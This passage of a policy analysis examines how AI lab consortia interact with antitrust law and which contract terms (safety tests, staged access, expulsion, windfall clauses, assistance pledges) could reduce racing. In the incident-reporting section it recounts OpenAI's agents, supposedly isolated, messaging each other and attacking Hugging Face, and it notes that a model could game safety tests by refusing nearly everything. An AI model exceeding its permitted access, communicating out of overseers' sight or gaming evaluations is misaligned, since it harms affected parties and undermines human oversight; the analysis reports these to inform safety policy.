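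Political support for a waiver is limited. Yildirim reports that two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, introduced a bill in July to give AI labs antitrust protection for some work on security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes a separate attempt to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. But Ferguson, though he had opposed withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. AI companies also asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, which the administration dismissed in October as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

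Some trailing firms and outside critics share this suspicion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the leaders' plans "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The White House Accord, which the companies signed eleven days after the lawsuit began, does not settle the legal question, because informal approval from officials gives no immunity. The Supreme Court held this in a 1940 case about oil companies that had coordinated with the government's knowledge.

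Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports a November survey of a panel on whether agreements to slow or coordinate AI releases need special protection. The most common view was that they do not, but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies may not trade competition for safety at all. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The experts answered anonymously and a business lobby chose the panel, so the survey is a rough guide to professional opinion and does not predict what a court would decide.

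### Can safety standards pass the rule of reason?

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology in 2021 that companies can design much of their cooperation on AI safety to comply with competition law. Safety standards are a good candidate because, unlike a pause, they leave each company free to release any model that meets them whenever it is ready. They can also improve competition. A careful developer can't charge more for a safe model if buyers can't distinguish it from an unsafe one, and a reliable test lets them do that.

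American courts accept many product standards on this basis, provided that companies don't use them to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic pipes out of its code. They argued that burning plastic gives off poisonous fumes. They won the vote by 394 to 390, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them, because private standard-setting is acceptable only with safeguards against this kind of manipulation. An AI standard that only closed models could meet could be challenged on the same grounds, and the outcome would depend partly on how fair the drafting process had been.

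The defence works less well for catastrophic risks. A test for data leaks helps customers choose a better product, so a court can count it as a benefit to competition. But a test for whether a model could help someone start an epidemic mainly protects people who never bought the model. After the engineers' case, an American court seems unlikely to count that benefit at all. Antitrust law thus reinforces firms' commercial bias towards standards that protect their customers.

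The EU is more flexible here. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors accept some benefits to society as a whole, provided the affected customers are among those who benefit substantially. Avoiding a catastrophe could meet that condition, since customers would be among the victims. The guidelines also treat many sustainability agreements as outside the ban on cartels, as Legal 500's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) explains, while American enforcers have become more suspicious of them. The Dutch competition authority let asphalt producers cooperate on cleaner production, but Legal 500 advises companies to be cautious about similar agreements in the United States because they may raise prices.

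European enforcers may still not welcome a coordinated slowdown. The EU's antitrust chief suggested in September 2026 that competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. At the same time, an American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them.

### How car makers held back cleaner technology

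Enforcers have good reasons to distrust safety cooperation. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had used a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to avoid competing with each other. They had agreed to share patents on pollution controls free of charge and, according to the complaint, to install new devices only on a date acceptable to all of them.

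An episode from 1964 suggests how much this mattered. The car makers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then announced that they could fit their own devices on the 1966 models too. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents for free.

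Sharing everything removed carmakers' reward for being first with a cleaner car. Drivers also had little reason to pay for devices that mostly cleaned other people's air, so without competition or regulation there was little pressure to develop them. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that share all their results but don't commit to a level of research also do less research. An AI consortium that shared all its safety research could have the same problem, since no member could win customers with a better safeguard.

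The European case involved newer technology but similar behaviour. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a liquid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and shared estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. This assured each company that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required.

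In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel for restricting technical development rather than prices or market shares. The Commission did accept the companies' common design for the AdBlue filler neck, their talks about the quality of the liquid and their joint work on software to control the dose.

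A consortium of AI labs could similarly build a shared set of safety tests and require every member to pass them, as long as any member remained free to test more thoroughly and to advertise that it did. If members agreed not to go beyond the shared tests, they would be doing what the German car makers did. Outsiders might find such an agreement hard to notice, but a member would have a strong reason to report it. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it told the Commission about the cartel.

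## Which terms would make a consortium less likely to intensify racing?

Competition law lets consortium members set most kinds of safety conditions for their joint project. They could write these conditions into their agreement, or a government could demand them in return for funding.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more willing to be careful if others are too: trust, large gains when everyone is careful, small losses for a company that is careful alone, small gains from cheating, and large losses when everyone is careless. A contract can do the most about two of these, by reducing what members gain from cheating and what careful members lose when their partners cheat.

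### Tests, staged access and expulsion

A consortium could withhold the joint model's weights from its members and the public until the model has passed safety tests. No member could then gain on its partners by skipping the tests. However, testing would delay access to the model. Five equal firms gain about a year on the leaders by pooling their compute, so three months of tests would use up a quarter of that gain.

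Members could get round this rule by retraining the model after they receive it, which can remove its safeguards or add dangerous skills, so the agreement has to cover retrained versions too. A developer could also pass safety tests by making the model refuse almost everything, unless the tests include harmless requests, as Scale AI's do.

Members should also decide in advance what happens if the model fails a safety test. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. Its safety framework listed no safeguards for that level, so OpenAI slowed Astra's training and designed them only then, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates who monitor the company's restructuring. Consortium members would find this harder because they would have to negotiate with competitors while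 the delay cost them all money.

Someone who doesn't profit from the release should judge the results. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the non-profit parent can halt a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay for models and met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff, and part-time board members may struggle to check what the company tells them.

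Under staged access, the consortium gives the model first to outside testers, then to members through a hosted service, then to members as weights, and finally to the public. The consortium can withdraw a flawed model before it hands over the weights, and can exclude a member that breaks the rules from the next stage. But members must wait longer to build products on the weights, and an impatient member could use the hosted service to distil a copy.

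Expulsion gives members a reason to obey the other terms. It deters a member that cares only about money if

cost of expulsion × chance of detection > gain from cheating.

If an early release is worth $30 million and the group detects half of all violations, expulsion has to cost the member more than $60 million to deter it. Expulsion from an open consortium would hardly cost that much, because the member could still use whatever the group publishes, especially if Nvidia releases the methods and evaluations for Nemotron 4 along with the weights, as it did for Nemotron 3. The group would also lose the expelled member's contributions, and it can't realistically expel the sponsor that supplies its compute. It could instead ask each member for a deposit that the member forfeits if it breaks the rules.

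### Safety research and incident reports

A firm under pressure can move compute from safety research to capability research. A fixed share for safety prevents this, and each member knows that its partners are paying too. The cost is modest. If members set aside 20% of their pooled compute, and the frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year, they fall back by

ln(1/0.8) / ln 5 = 0.14 years,

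or about seven weeks.

Almost any member could cheat by presenting some of its product development as safety research, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Informal promises are also easy to abandon. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but dissolved the team within a year.

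A duty to report incidents makes admitting one less damaging, because every member has to do so. But reports may still help competitors and people who want to sue. A member can avoid reporting by deciding that an event wasn't serious, or by not looking for problems.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how easily a company can misjudge an event in good faith. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation that later led to the attack, and advised that stopping it "was not required". A rule that covered only serious incidents would probably have produced no report until July. A better rule would list events that members must always report, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model.

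Outside assessors could check whether members follow these rules. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A consortium could pay for one such team to visit all its members, which would cost small firms less than hiring their own.

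### Giving rivals a stake in success

In the example of two firms competing for a $10 billion market, a firm that skipped its tests could expect $8 billion instead of $5 billion. Suppose a firm that releases first must pay its rival 40% of its revenue. If the rival tests, a firm that rushes can then expect only $4 billion (10 minus 4 for the rival and 2 for the risk of failure), which is less than the $5 billion it would get by testing. If the rival rushes, a firm gets $4 billion by testing and $3 billion by rushing too. Both firms therefore test, as they would with any share above 30%.

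Under the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies instead promise to give good causes a large part of any extreme profits they make from AI. A company that loses the race still benefits if it cares about those causes more than about its rival's profits.

Bova and colleagues calculated when firms would accept such a clause in the Armstrong model, where a leader cuts its safety level as its challenger gets closer. Let s be the leader's safety level without the clause, and let d measure how little firms value the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The smallest donation that makes the leader fully safe is a share

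τ = (1 − s) / (1 − ds)

of its winnings. The leader keeps or gives away money that is worth 1 − τd to it in total. The table uses d = 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, and values winning without a disaster or a donation at 1.

| Leader's lead | Safety without the clause | Share donated | Leader's payoff without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 84% | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
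| 0.4 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader is much better off under the clause even after giving away two thirds of its winnings, because without the clause a disaster would destroy those winnings 60% of the time. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader is already fully safe without the clause, so any donation is a loss. A leader might refuse the clause while the consortium is far behind and accept it once the consortium has come close.

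Firms can also sign before they know who will lead. In the example that Bova and colleagues use most, two firms would agree to donate everything if they considered the donation at most 40% as bad as a disaster. Once they know who is ahead, the winner would prefer a weaker clause, but usually still prefers the original clause to none.

These results depend on a model in which safety responds strongly to incentives and everyone keeps their promises. A real winner could spend its profits on growth and have little left to donate, or become too powerful for a court to control.

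The leader could also offer the consortium a share of its winnings. Suppose the leader's lead is 0.2 and it promises the consortium 25%. By the logic of the Armstrong model, the consortium's enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. Its payoff after paying the consortium rises from 0.4 to 0.6 (75% of 0.8). Competition authorities might object, because firms that share profits have less reason to compete on price.

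### Offering to help a leader

OpenAI made a more radical promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits it, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before continuing. The Charter remains on OpenAI's website, and agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company to publish it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to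 confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

A firm can avoid a promise to stop competing by denying that the conditions apply. In 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Anthropic's models score slightly higher than OpenAI's, so Anthropic plausibly meets the example trigger in OpenAI's Charter, yet the two companies still compete. OpenAI has not necessarily broken its promise, because it could argue that Anthropic isn't ahead or doesn't share its values, and the Charter gives nobody else the right to decide.

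OpenAI and Microsoft had similar trouble with a contract that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) describes how they reportedly first defined AGI by profits of about $100 billion and later gave an expert panel the job of verifying it. In April 2026 they agreed on payments that no longer depended on technological progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. A consortium could choose a narrower trigger, such as a leader's model automating a set list of AI research tasks, and name the judges in advance.

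A promise to assist may suit laggards better than it suited OpenAI, because they give up a smaller chance of winning. Suppose a consortium has a one in ten chance of beating the leader to a $100 billion prize, and racing leaves a 40% chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize. The consortium's expected gain from racing is $4 billion. If it instead lends the leader its chips and testers, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 80%, and a 5% share of the prize also has an expected value of $4 billion. With any larger share, the consortium does better by helping. Under a deal at 5%, the leader's expected gain would rise from $36 billion to $76 billion.

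The drawback for everyone else is that one project would face less competition just as it became most powerful. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Consortium members could make their help conditional on outside oversight of the leader. They would also need legal advice before agreeing to stop competing.

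### What the two consortia have published

In the table, "absent" means the published plans cover the subject but don't include the term, and "undisclosed" means a private agreement could contain it.

| Term | Nemotron Coalition | Project Tapestry |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Undisclosed, though Nvidia has its own review | Absent |
| Staged access for safety | Undisclosed | Absent |
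| Fixed share of compute for safety | Undisclosed | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Expulsion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Shared profits | Undisclosed | Absent |
| Offer to assist a leader | Absent | Absent |

Neither group has published any of the seven terms, and a secret promise would be of little use because it could not reassure a leader. Nvidia expects members to keep building their own models, which is hard to combine with a promise to stop competing. In December Nvidia presented Model Risk Bench as a tool for businesses, not as a test that Nemotron 4 must pass before release.

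Project Tapestry has published more detail, but more of these terms are missing. The AI Alliance makes progress to each stage depend on technical results, partners' commitments, compute, data and funding, but not on safety. Partners keep the value they create with the model, so they have no stake in each other's success. They also exchange weights throughout training, so no one can test the finished model before they have a copy. The project's work on alignment concerns whether a model's behaviour reflects a particular culture, not whether the model is dangerous. The partners are still drafting their legal framework, so they could add safety terms fairly easily.

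### Observations that would settle the question

Three measurements could show whether a consortium makes firms hurry or calms the race.

| Measurement | If the consortium intensifies racing | If it calms the race |
|---|---|---|
| Members' separate training runs | As many and as large as before, allowing for general growth | Fewer or smaller |
| Leaders' testing time after a consortium release | Shorter | Unchanged or longer |
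| Members' safety spending per unit of compute | Falls faster than at similar firms outside | Falls more slowly, or rises |

Members' training runs are the easiest to observe, but they need to be compared with those of similar firms outside the consortium, because almost everyone's runs are growing. If a member's largest separate run triples in size in a year while outsiders' runs grow fivefold, the member's run is 40% smaller than expected. Mistral's decision to train Mistral Large 4 alone is an early sign against the calming hypothesis, though Mistral might have trained an even larger model without the coalition.

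The time leaders spend testing their models is the most direct evidence of how they react to a consortium, but it takes the longest to collect. Suppose that testing times typically vary by about ten days from one model to the next, and that competition from a consortium shortens them by five days on average. Researchers would need data on about 63 releases before the change and 63 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If three leaders each release a model every six weeks, collecting data on all 126 releases would take almost five years. A ten-day reduction would be detectable in a little over one year. Automation also shortens tests, so researchers should record what the tests covered as well as how long they took. Embedded assessors would be well placed to record both.

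Safety spending has to be measured relative to compute, because a growing company's safety budget can rise more slowly than its compute. If the budget doubles while compute grows fivefold, safety spending per unit of compute falls by 60%. That drop may not reflect carelessness, since chips get cheaper and one good safety method can protect many models. It also matters how members compare with outside firms on this measure, but firms rarely publish the figures needed for that comparison. A government that funds a consortium could demand them.

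### Would strict terms drive away the firms that most need them?

Strict terms burden careless firms the most. Suppose a consortium tests its joint model for five months. A firm that would have tested its own model for four months is delayed by one month. A careless firm that would have tested for only one month is delayed by four, and may decide to stay out.

Whether a careless firm accepts strict terms depends on what else it gains by joining. If pooling brings each member a year closer to the leaders and the terms set the careless firm back four months, it is still eight months better off as a member. But if the consortium publishes its model, the firm can get most of this benefit without joining, and the delay may well outweigh the remaining benefit of membership. An open consortium should therefore attach its strictest terms to something outsiders can't copy, such as time on a government's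 supercomputer or discounted chips.

A careless firm that stays out of the consortium remains weaker and so puts less pressure on the leaders, but several such firms could form a laxer consortium of their own. Lax terms don't solve this problem, because they can attract careless firms without making them more careful. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted heavy polluters but did not get them to pollute less.

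A consortium could make strict terms easier to accept by applying them only once its models reach a set level of capability. Bova and colleagues make a similar point about the windfall clause, which costs firms little to sign while enormous profits still seem unlikely. Members might leave as their models approach the threshold, so they should pay their deposits when they join.
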